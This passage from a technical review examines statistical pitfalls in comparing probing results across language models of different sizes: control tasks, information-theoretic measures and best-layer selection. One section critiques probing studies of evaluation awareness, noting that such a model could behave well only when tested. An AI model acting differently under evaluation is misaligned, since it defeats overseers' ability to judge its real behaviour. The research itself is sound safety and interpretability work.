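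The effect of training on control accuracy also varies. Resetting GPT-2 lowered control accuracy, but in Hewitt and Liang's experiments it was higher for the untrained network (75.7%) than for either trained ELMo layer. One likely reason is that the untrained network kept ELMo's trained word embeddings.

Width can raise control accuracy too, and a simplified case shows by how much. Suppose a dataset has N equally frequent words, each with a single vector of activations that never changes with context. The coordinates are uncorrelated, a coin decides each word's control label, and the probe is an unpenalised least-squares fit. Each word's own label then contributes a fraction d/N to its prediction, and the other labels add noise with variance (d/N)(1 − d/N). The test set contains the same vectors as the training set, so the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences is

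Φ(√(d/(N − d)))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 words, this gives 62% at width 896, 77% at 3,584 and 98.3% at 8,192. If accuracy on the real task were 99% at every width, selectivity would fall from 37 to 22 to less than 1, although the real feature is equally readable in all three layers. In real layers the effect should be weaker, since a word's activations vary with context and a few frequent words make up much of the data.

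Results on real models show a milder version of this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports results for probes that predict inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. The figures below are for layers a quarter of the way through each network. Control accuracy is the difference between the two reported scores.

| Model | Width | Inflection | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
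| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 94.8 | 37.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 97.0 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 97.4 | 48.6 | 48.8 |
| BERT Base | 768 | 97.1 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| BERT Large | 1,024 | 97.2 | 51.3 | 45.9 |

In both families, the larger models have higher accuracy and lower selectivity, but the pattern is unusually clear at this depth. From the middle of the network onwards, the three GPT-2 models differ by at most 2.2 points in selectivity, which does not consistently rise or fall with size. Width therefore does not lower selectivity at every depth, and a study that measures only one depth could report either a decline with size or no trend.

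### An example with a ceiling

Consider two invented models and a linear probe for part of speech.

| Invented model | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92 | 60 | 32 |
| Large | 97 | 75 | 22 |

The probe reads both part of speech and word identity more accurately from the large model, so that model's lower selectivity doesn't show that it represents parts of speech less well. With a control accuracy of 75%, its selectivity could be at most 25 points, which is still lower than the small model's, even if the probe were perfect on the real task. Control accuracy has much more room to rise than accuracy on the real task, which is already close to its ceiling.

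These results also don't show that the large model has better features for part of speech. Its probe gets 5 more words in every 100 right than the small model's on the real task, and 15 more on the control task. If the small model's probe mistagged a third of those 15 words on the real task, better memorisation could account for the whole improvement. A researcher could test both probes on words that never occur in their training data. Memorised tags wouldn't help with these words, so any remaining gap would have to come from something that generalises across words.

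The ranking also depends on defining selectivity as a difference. Dividing selectivity by the gap between control accuracy and 100% reverses the ranking, giving 32/40 = 80% for the small model and 22/25 = 88% for the large one. For ELMo with the linear probe, the same calculation gives 90% for both layers, so the 5.4-point difference in selectivity disappears. But with a probe that has a hidden layer of 1,000 units, the second layer still scores higher, 75% to 63%. There is no theoretical reason to prefer dividing to subtracting, but a conclusion that depends on this choice is weak. Reporting both accuracies is more informative than reporting only their difference.

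Low selectivity is close to inevitable for some properties. *Model Internal Sleuthing* also trained probes to predict a word's lexeme, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and found selectivity close to zero in most cases. It concludes that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe can legitimately do this task by memorising words, and low selectivity cannot show that the representation lacks the property.

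Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences. If every sentence gets its own random binary label and no sentence recurs, held-out control accuracy is 50% for a model of any size. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points, which doesn't correct for a more expressive probe. This problem affects probes for true and false statements, and Li and Kim's grammaticality probes, which they tested on new sentences.

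A control task can also assign random labels to recurring items other than single words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, gave random values to pairs and triples of words when their probes predicted statistics of word sequences. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state copied from a chain of reasoning steps will still lead the model to succeed. The model succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore gives all states at one position the same random label.

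*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends reporting control-task baselines and using the simplest adequate probe. It also says that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable for a single model, but a model with higher selectivity than another does not necessarily encode the property better.

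### Can one representation contain more information than another?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of restraining probes. If probing asks how much information a representation R carries about a property T, they argue, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A probe's prediction loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the best estimate comes from the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is.

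Their next step undermines comparisons between models. A network computes its activations R from the sentence S alone. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on S can increase the information it carries about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Activations are real numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same ones. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence from its activations, and the same inequality gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). The two quantities are therefore equal, whatever the size of the network.

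If "encodes more" means "contains more information", the claim that a large model encodes grammar better than a small one is therefore false for any pair of models that meet this mild condition. The claim can be true only if it means that the information is easier to extract from the large model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading but note that ease of extraction is hard to define, and they leave the definition to future work.

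They also criticise control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selecting probes for high selectivity means selecting probes that are bad at memorising. Learning words is part of knowing a language, they argue, so it is unclear why a probe should lose credit for it. As a replacement they propose control functions. A control function c reduces each representation to something simpler, such as the identity of the word, and the gain is the information lost in doing so:

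G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using fastText vectors, which ignore context, as the control. For English parts of speech, the estimated gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. The estimate was negative in six languages, including −0.13 bits in Turkish. By the theorem, a true gain cannot be negative, so estimates from finite data can be off by at least this much. The error may well be larger for a wider layer, which has more weights to estimate.

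Word-level control functions do not correct a comparison between models of different sizes. Both models read the same words, so I(T; c(R)) is the same for both and cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. The difference in gain is therefore just the difference in the probes' prediction losses, as it would be without a control. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity and gain have very similar errors if both use prediction loss in place of accuracy. That result applies to choosing a probe for a given model. Between models, selectivity changes with how easily a probe can read word identity, but gain does not.

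### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition of ease of extraction. Its opening example is a set of intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's sense they carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who cannot break the code can't use it. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

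I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T | R) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve given R, and H_V(T) is the lowest achievable without R. Decoding the messages raises the usable information, so computation can create usable information even though it cannot create Shannon information. *Data Checklist* (2024) states that a transformation can only make existing information more usable.

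In the first section's example, the property is "a truth about Paris or a falsehood about Rome". For linear probes, the two original coordinates contain 0 bits of usable information about this property, and adding their product as a third coordinate raises that to 1 bit. The mutual information between the coordinates and the property is 1 bit in both cases. A large model can therefore encode a property better than a small one, in the sense that it makes more of the same information usable by a linear probe.

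Width is still a confound because the family V depends on it. "All linear probes" means functions with 896 weights for one layer and 8,192 for another, so the two models are measured with different families of probes. With unlimited data, useless extra coordinates would make no difference, because the best probe would give them zero weight. But the extra coordinates of an untrained network can help a linear probe, so each width still needs an untrained baseline.

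When data is limited, even useless coordinates affect a probe's results. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for this by measuring how much information a probe can extract after seeing a given number of examples. This measure reflects how easy the information is to extract and, like usable information, can increase when a representation is processed. But it also depends on the probe's prior, which has to cover more weights in a wider layer.

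A related method handles memorised words better. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline B, such as the word's identity, plus a block of zeros, and another on B plus the representation. The difference in loss estimates the usable information that the representation adds to B. A larger model gets no higher score for making word identity easier to read, because every probe already has it. This removes the ambiguity in the invented example above, though the second probe still has one more input for every coordinate of the layer.

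### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, use compression to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In their setup, a sender who knows all n labels transmits them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, a probe can greatly reduce the bits needed for the labels, but the receiver needs the probe too. The total message length therefore includes both the bits needed to describe the probe and the bits needed to correct its errors.

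Their online code avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any compression, which takes log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on these labels. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through the dataset:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations, probe trained on labels 1 to tᵢ)

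Suppose 1,000 binary labels are split into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 100 bits, one per label. If the probe's loss on the next three blocks is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, the total is 100 + 30 + 40 + 60 = 230 bits. A probe that learns more slowly, with losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, needs 370 bits even though its final accuracy is the same.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In the table, "layer 0" is ELMo's word embeddings, and lengths are in kilobits.

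| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code length: real | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to encode. Accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, but code length was never shorter for the random tags. This is good evidence that description length corrects for the probe's expressivity when the representation stays the same.

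Description length and selectivity favour different layers. The real tags take fewer bits to encode at layer 1 than at layer 2 (96 against 115), and accuracy also favours layer 1. Layer 2 does better only on the difference between control and real scores, whether those scores are accuracies, as in selectivity, or description lengths (602 against 419).

Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that keeps the trained word embeddings but has random weights above them. These are the online code lengths for four tasks, in kilobits:

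| Task | Word embeddings only | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Grammatical relations | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Phrase types | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 |

For part of speech, the code is 35% shorter with the trained layer than with the untrained one. The accuracies look close, at 97.8% and 95.7%, but error rates show the difference at least as clearly as code length does here, because the trained layer cuts errors by almost half, from 4.3% to 2.2%. Description length doesn't replace an untrained baseline, since the untrained layer also provides a large part of the compression. Of the bits that the trained layer saves over word embeddings alone, the untrained one saves 62% for part of speech and 68% for grammatical relations, though only 9% for semantic roles.

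All these layers have 1,024 coordinates, so the experiments don't show what happens when width changes. In theory, when labels greatly outnumber weights, learning the d weights of an unpenalised probe adds roughly (d/2) log₂ n bits to the online code, where n is the number of labels. With a million binary labels, that is 9 kilobits at width 896 and 82 kilobits at width 8,192. A wide layer would therefore get a longer code than a narrow one even if both contained the same features. This would bias the comparison against the larger model, which is the opposite of the usual worry about expressive probes. A well-chosen penalty reduces the added length.

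Voita and Titov's second method, the variational code, transmits the probe itself. It describes each weight by a probability distribution rather than an exact value, and the number of bits this takes depends on how far the distribution is from a prior that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. Their prior favours weights of zero, which lets training remove useless parts of the probe. At ELMo's first layer, the probe for real tags keeps 664 of its 1,024 inputs and only 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the control probe keeps 824 inputs and 272 and 260 units. With such a prior, useless coordinates in a wide layer should add little to the description length.

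A probe's description length depends on the prior over its weights. Under a standard normal prior, a weight of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits to encode. If another layer holds the same feature with activations ten times as large, the weight becomes 0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.01 and takes 5.9 bits, although the predictions are identical. Comparing models therefore requires either a prior under which description length does not depend on activation scale, or activations rescaled to a common scale.

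### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that one can always choose a prior that favours certain probes. They propose reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, by training many probes on each representation and plotting one against the other. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises this trade-off in one number.

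Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes for each combination of language, representation and task, and 50 more with zero to five hidden layers. On part-of-speech labelling, when complexity was measured by the size of the weights, vectors that ignore context beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since looking up each word in a table of training labels already gives 86% in English. On the harder task of reconstructing the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText. In Marathi, the language with the least data, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT.

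When models differ in width, the result depends on the measure of probe complexity. One such measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix, which for a probe with a single output is the length of its weight vector. Suppose a wide layer holds nine identical copies of a feature that a narrow layer holds once. The probe can spread its weight over the copies, which reduces the norm to a third and makes the wide layer seem to need a simpler probe.

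Rank, another of their measures, does not depend on the layer's width. A rank-10 probe for 45 tags has 9,410 weights on a layer with 896 coordinates and 82,370 on a layer with 8,192, but the two probes are equally complex by this measure.

A third measure of complexity is the probe's training accuracy on shuffled labels, which puts the wide layer at a disadvantage. The formula for memorising words also applies to 10,000 separate training examples with random labels. An unpenalised linear probe fits 62% of them at width 896 and 98.3% at width 8,192, so its complexity on the wide layer is close to the maximum. If a study used only this probe and it scored 99% on the real task in both layers, the narrow layer would have about 22 times the hypervolume of the wide one. Adding probes with a lower rank or a stronger penalty would fill in the missing part of the wide layer's frontier. The study therefore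 has to include probes that are simple enough for the widest layer in the comparison.

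## Does picking the best layer or neuron favour the larger model?

The corrections in the previous section apply to one layer at a time, but researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the best score. This gives an 80-layer model 80 attempts at a high score, compared with 24 for a 24-layer model. Searching for the best single neuron (one coordinate inside a layer) gives a large model hundreds of thousands of attempts. Because every score contains some noise, more attempts tend to raise the best score even if no part of the larger model is any better.

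### The maximum of many noisy scores

Suppose a model has M equally good layers, and each measured score is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. The average of the M scores is unbiased, but the highest one is too high. To estimate by how much, find the height t, in standard errors, that only about one of the M scores should exceed. The chance that a single score exceeds t is roughly e^(−t²/2), so we need M × e^(−t²/2) = 1, which gives

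t = √(2 ln M)

The true expected maximum is about half a standard error lower, but it grows in the same slow way.

| Candidates M | √(2 ln M) | Expected maximum, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 1.63 |
| 24 | 2.52 | 1.95 |
| 80 | 2.96 | 2.43 |

Going from 24 to 80 layers adds only about half a standard error. (Similarity studies that report the best pair of layers from two models have far more candidates, up to 6,400 for two 80-layer models.)

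The effect is even smaller in real models because their layers are not independent. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so neighbouring layers share most of their content, and their probes tend to fail on the same test items. If the noise in the scores of every pair of layers has correlation ρ, the shared part raises or lowers all scores together and cannot affect which is highest. The expected inflation is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, searching 24 layers inflates the score by 0.62 standard errors, about as much as searching two independent layers would. Searching 80 layers inflates it by 0.77 standard errors, less than searching three independent layers would.

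The number of independent candidates also depends on how the correlation fades with distance. If it fades over a fixed number of layers, say four, the 24-layer model has about 6 independent candidates and the 80-layer model about 20. If it fades over a fixed fraction of the network, say a twelfth, both have about 12, and the deeper model gains nothing from its extra layers.

Selection inflates a score most when all layers are about equally good, because noise then decides which one is picked. When one layer is clearly best, noise rarely changes the choice. A small model whose layers are all near chance may therefore gain more from the search than a large model with one excellent layer, so selection can also make a real difference between the models look smaller.

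### The dispute over evaluation awareness

A model with evaluation awareness can tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). Such a model could behave well only during tests, so safety researchers want to know whether this ability grows with model size. Probing studies measure only whether a model's activations separate test prompts from deployment prompts.

Two such studies follow nearly the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions. Both start from 203 synthetic pairs, in which one version ends with an answer that fits a test and the other with an answer that fits deployment. At each layer, the difference between the two versions' average activations gives a direction, as in Li and Kim's probe. The researchers then project 400 new prompts, 200 of each kind, onto this direction and compute the AUROC. If every prompt of one kind is compared with every prompt of the other, the AUROC is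 the share of comparisons that the projection ranks correctly (0.5 is chance). The model's score is the AUROC at its best layer.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report results for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They score each model by how far its best AUROC is from 0.5, and find that this distance grows with model size as a power law. They name only ten models in the four families they analyse: five from Gemma-3, two each from Llama-3.1 and Phi-3, and one GPT-OSS. The 15 may include models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which they tested but left out of the main analysis.

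Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such law.

| Model | Layers | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.711 | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.791 | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 0.792 | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 0.690 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.754 | 0.021 |
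| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.694 | 0.430 |

Scores fall with size in Gemma 2 and go up and down in Qwen 2.5. In a straight-line fit over all 11 models, AUROC falls by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, but 11 related models are too few for this to be strong evidence.

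Qwen 2.5 is the only model family in both studies, and Chaudhary and colleagues also found no rise with size there. The two studies disagree about the general law, and the evidence for and against it comes from different families.

### How much could the search over layers explain?

With 200 prompts of each kind, a direction unrelated to the distinction has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of √(401/(12 × 200 × 200)), or about 0.029. Measuring distance from 0.5 counts chance deviations both above and below it, which has almost the same effect as doubling the number of candidates. By chance alone, the best of 24 independent layers lies about 0.065 from 0.5, and the best of 80 about 0.077. More than tripling the number of layers therefore adds about 0.012 to the distance, and correlation between layers reduces this difference.

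This effect is far too small to produce the differences in Manek's table. In Gemma 2 it would favour the larger models, which have more layers to choose from, yet they score lower. The drop from 0.756 to 0.586 is between four and five standard errors. The 27B model's score of 0.586 is close to what picking the best layer would give from noise alone. If its 46 layers were independent and contained no signal, the best would be at least 0.086 away from 0.5 about one time in eight.

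The calculation assumes that the only noise comes from the limited number of test prompts. But the direction is also uncertain, and a poor direction can still score well. Test prompts and deployment prompts differ in length, format and topic, so many directions separate them to some extent. If the difference between the two groups accounts for 2% of a layer's variance, and the other 98% is spread over many directions, a random direction typically has an AUROC of about 0.58 or 0.42. The best of 24 independent random directions would then be about 0.17 from 0.5, and the best of 80 about 0.21, which is as far from 0.5 as several of the peaks in the table. Extra depth still adds only about 0.03, but a high peak is much weaker evidence of evaluation awareness than the standard error of 0.029 suggests. Neither study reports scores for random directions, the obvious baseline.

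Later results also suggest that these directions are unstable. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that the AUROC of three small models jumps between neighbouring layers and sometimes falls below 0.5. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, probed 20 models on part of the same benchmark and found an AUROC near 0.5 when averaged over layers. The best layers had AUROCs from about 0.60 to 0.86, which did not clearly rise with model size. When they had 37 models classify transcripts themselves, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 per tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family.

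### Sign, sampling and exclusion

Measuring the distance from 0.5 treats an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to 0.7. Manek argues that the sign can be ignored because the direction comes from activations at the answer token, while the test score averages over all tokens of a prompt, so a higher projection need not mean "more like a test".

Folding the scale in this way adds less than 0.01 to the chance maximum at either depth, but it can change what a trend means. If three models of increasing size had AUROCs of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, their distances from 0.5 would be 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, which looks like steady growth in evaluation awareness. But a monitor built from the synthetic pairs would be wrong more often with each larger model. Reporting the signed AUROC next to the distance would show whether this has happened.

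Sparse sampling is a more serious problem for the power law. Outside Gemma-3, each family in the main analysis has one or two sizes, and two sizes can only show a rise or a fall. In the 15 possible pairs of Manek's six Qwen 2.5 models, the larger model scores higher in 7 and lower in 8, so a study with two of these models could have reported either trend. As in Li and Kim's study, pooling the families mixes size with training recipe, because Gemma-3 is at the bottom of the size range and Llama-3.1 at the top.

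Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its pattern across layers was unusual and its models had reportedly seen some benchmarks in training. The pattern is a result of the experiment, so excluding a family on that basis makes the remaining data look more regular. They kept Gemma-3-27B, although it peaks at layer 3 and they compare it to Qwen2.5-32B, which peaks at layer 2.

Manek tested the contamination explanation and found that no model, given the first 60% of a benchmark question, came close to reproducing the rest. The benchmark text was also harder for every model to predict than a comparison set, whereas memorised text should be easier. The comparison set shares some questions with the benchmark, and these tests cannot detect more general exposure to writing about AI evaluations. Still, the results remove most of the reason for excluding Qwen. With Qwen included and more sizes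 per family, the evidence does not support a general power law.

### Relative and absolute depth

Layer 10 is 42% of the way through a 24-layer network but 12.5% of the way through an 80-layer one. Most comparisons across sizes therefore use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. On this scale, Manek found the peak near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models and at the very beginning in the 14B and 32B models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the test setting more abstractly and make it available earlier.

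A simpler explanation for the 14B model's AUROC of 0.754 is that it reflects which words the two kinds of prompt contain. Manek counts layers from 1 and reads each one before its attention step, which combines information from different tokens. A relative depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer network is layer 1, where each token's activations would still be its word embedding. Averaging these embeddings over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count. The direction would depend only on the embeddings of the answer letters, since the network hasn't yet processed the questions.

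The location of a maximum is also less stable than its height. If a model has two peaks of nearly equal height, one in an early layer and one in a late layer, a small change in the test prompts can move the reported depth from one to the other. A plot of all layers would show both peaks instead of only the higher one.

### Single neurons

The number of candidates grows much faster in a search over neurons than in a search over layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia models with sparse probes, linear probes limited to k neurons. With k = 1, fitting the probe means searching for the one neuron that best predicts a feature. The neurons are the coordinates inside each layer's feedforward block, which has four times as many coordinates as the residual stream.

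| Model | Layers | Neurons | Expected maximum by chance, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 12,288 | 3.9 |
| 160M | 12 | 36,864 | 4.2 |
| 410M | 24 | 98,304 | 4.4 |
| 1B | 16 | 131,072 | 4.4 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 196,608 | 4.5 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 327,680 | 4.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 524,288 | 4.7 |

The last column assumes that the neurons are independent and carry no information, and that the best one is picked and scored on the same data. On 1,000 balanced test items, the best neuron would then reach about 56% accuracy in the smallest model and 57.5% in the largest. Selection therefore inflates accuracy considerably at both sizes, but the difference between them is small.

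Gurnee and colleagues avoid most of this inflation by choosing neurons on training data and scoring them on a held-out test set, where a neuron that scored well by luck loses its advantage. They then report the best held-out score across layers, which can still favour the larger model because the smallest has 6 layers to choose from and the largest has 32. If the layers were independent, this would inflate the largest model's score by about 0.8 standard errors more than the smallest's.

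Having more neurons gives a second advantage that held-out data cannot remove. Suppose a feature is one direction in a 50-dimensional space, and each neuron responds to a random direction in it. The best of 12,288 neurons has a correlation of about 0.54 with the feature, and the best of 524,288 has about 0.62. The higher correlation will hold up on new data, even though it comes from having more neurons and not from any training to represent the feature.

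A study can check for this by replacing the neurons with the same number of random combinations of them. For 21 compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best coordinates after randomly mixing the layer, averaged over five mixings. The neurons predicted the compound words better than the random combinations did. To correct a trend with size, a study would need this comparison for each feature and each model.

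The number of candidate neurons alone doesn't seem to explain their results on scale. They probed more than 100 features in ten groups. On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons, most clearly for programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech and compound words changed little, even though the largest model has 43 times as many neurons as the smallest. For some of the simplest text features, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations.

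Gurnee and colleagues propose that larger models learn rarer features that smaller ones lack, and also split broad features into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. The best single neuron for "all capitals" would score lower in the large model, even though that model distinguishes more kinds of capitalised text.

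A high-scoring neuron can also affect predictions less in a larger model. In the 70M model, setting one French-language neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9B model, removing one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Some properties have no good single neuron. Probes that told true from false factual statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer.

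### Choosing the layer on other data

Held-out data can also remove the inflation from choosing a layer. Researchers can split the examples into three groups, choose the layer that does best on two of them, and score that layer on the third. They repeat this until each group has been scored once, then average the three results. Luck on a group then doesn't affect which layer is scored on it. The estimate tends to be slightly low, because the chosen layer is sometimes not the best one.

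Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, used this method to study what 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters represent about spelling, such as the last letter of a word. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model, so that each model had the same number of candidates. The selection optimism, which is the amount by which the ordinary best-layer accuracy exceeds the held-out version, was between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task. With about 800 examples and an accuracy of 70%, 12 independent and equally good layers would give about 0.026. The measured values are smaller, which is consistent with layers that are correlated or differ in quality.

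Before the final analysis, they decided to revise their earlier results if the optimism exceeded 0.03 and its correlation with depth exceeded 0.5. Neither value exceeded its threshold. The correlation ranged from −0.57 to 0.48 across tasks and was mostly negative. This is weaker evidence about depth than it seems, because every model had 12 candidates. Their preliminary runs are more informative about depth because they probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidates, and took the maximum. Average accuracies in those runs differed from the final ones by at most 0.021.

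The method also has a small data leak. It chooses a layer for the first group using the accuracy on the second, but the probe that produced this accuracy was partly trained on the first. Preventing this requires another round of splitting inside the training data. Acharya and colleagues did not do this, but the small optimism they measured suggests that it would change the results little.

Even a perfect choice of layer on held-out data can mix different signals. When a prompt asks for a word's last letter, the probe's accuracy has an early bump at about 10% depth, which is similar in models of all sizes, and a later rise that is much stronger in larger models. The chosen layer can therefore be at the early bump in a small model and in the later rise in a large one. Acharya and colleagues separated the two by repeating the analysis within the first quarter and the second half of each network.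 The effect of asking the question grew with model size in the second half but not in the first quarter, whereas a single best-layer score would have shown only that it grew.

A probe that takes all layers as input, like Wu and Wei's, avoids picking the best layer, so a deeper model no longer gets extra attempts. But the probe has more weights when the model is deeper, which brings back the earlier problem of probe expressivity.

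### Do larger models gain more from the search?

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested how much searching for the best place to probe improves on the usual choice, the residual stream after the final layer. They probed eight locations inside every layer and picked the one with the highest test accuracy, so their gains are somewhat inflated.

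For image models, they found no significant effect of size. They compared three or four sizes in each of four families on 18 datasets, and a test based on how the sizes rank within each dataset gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.89. In DINOv3, for example, the average gain was 1.1 percentage points in both the smallest model, with tens of millions of parameters, and the largest, with 7 billion. With so few sizes, the test could have missed a modest trend, but a large advantage for bigger models would probably have shown up.

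In language models, the gain did tend to grow with model size. The next table gives average accuracies over 24 text classification tasks. The "fixed location" is the output of the second normalisation step, just before the feedforward block, in the layer 60% of the way through the network.

| Model | Layers | Final layer | Fixed location | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 55.5 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
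| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 56.6 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 1B | 16 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama3 3B | 28 | 58.9 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama3 8B | 32 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3 1B | 26 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3 4B | 34 | 60.9 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 48 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The number of candidate locations does not explain why the gain over the final layer grows with model size. The 4B and 8B Qwen3 models both have 36 layers and therefore 288 candidate locations, yet the gain rises from 3.6 points to 4.1. Using the fixed location requires no search within a model, and its advantage over the final layer also grows with size in all three families. Odonnat and colleagues chose that location after seeing the results, but they used the same one for every model.

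Probing only the final layer can therefore hide part of a real difference. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy rises by 2.1 points at the final layer and by 3.5 points at the fixed location. A fixed relative depth can also make comparisons between families unfair, because the best depth is around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3. Probing all three at either depth would disadvantage any family whose best depth is the other one.

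## Why does canonical correlation make wide layers look alike?

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures the similarity of two layers by finding a weighted sum of each layer's coordinates so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. With wide layers, CCA can adjust so many weights that it finds strong correlations even between unrelated layers, for much the same reason that a probe on a wide layer can fit random labels.

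### How CCA works

The calculation starts with two tables of activations for the same n inputs, one with d₁ columns and the other with d₂. Once each column's average has been subtracted, three steps remain.

1. Whiten each table. Rotate its axes until the coordinates no longer correlate with each other, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that every direction has variance 1.
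2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix, which holds the correlation between every whitened coordinate of the first table and every whitened coordinate of the second.
3. Find the singular values of this matrix. This amounts to rotating both tables again until each coordinate correlates with at most one coordinate of the other table. The correlations that remain are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, each between 0 and 1.

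There are as many canonical correlations as the narrower layer has columns. The similarity score is their average, or the average of their squares.

Whitening the two invented tables from the first section leaves both with the same two columns. One column is +1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, and the other is +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1.

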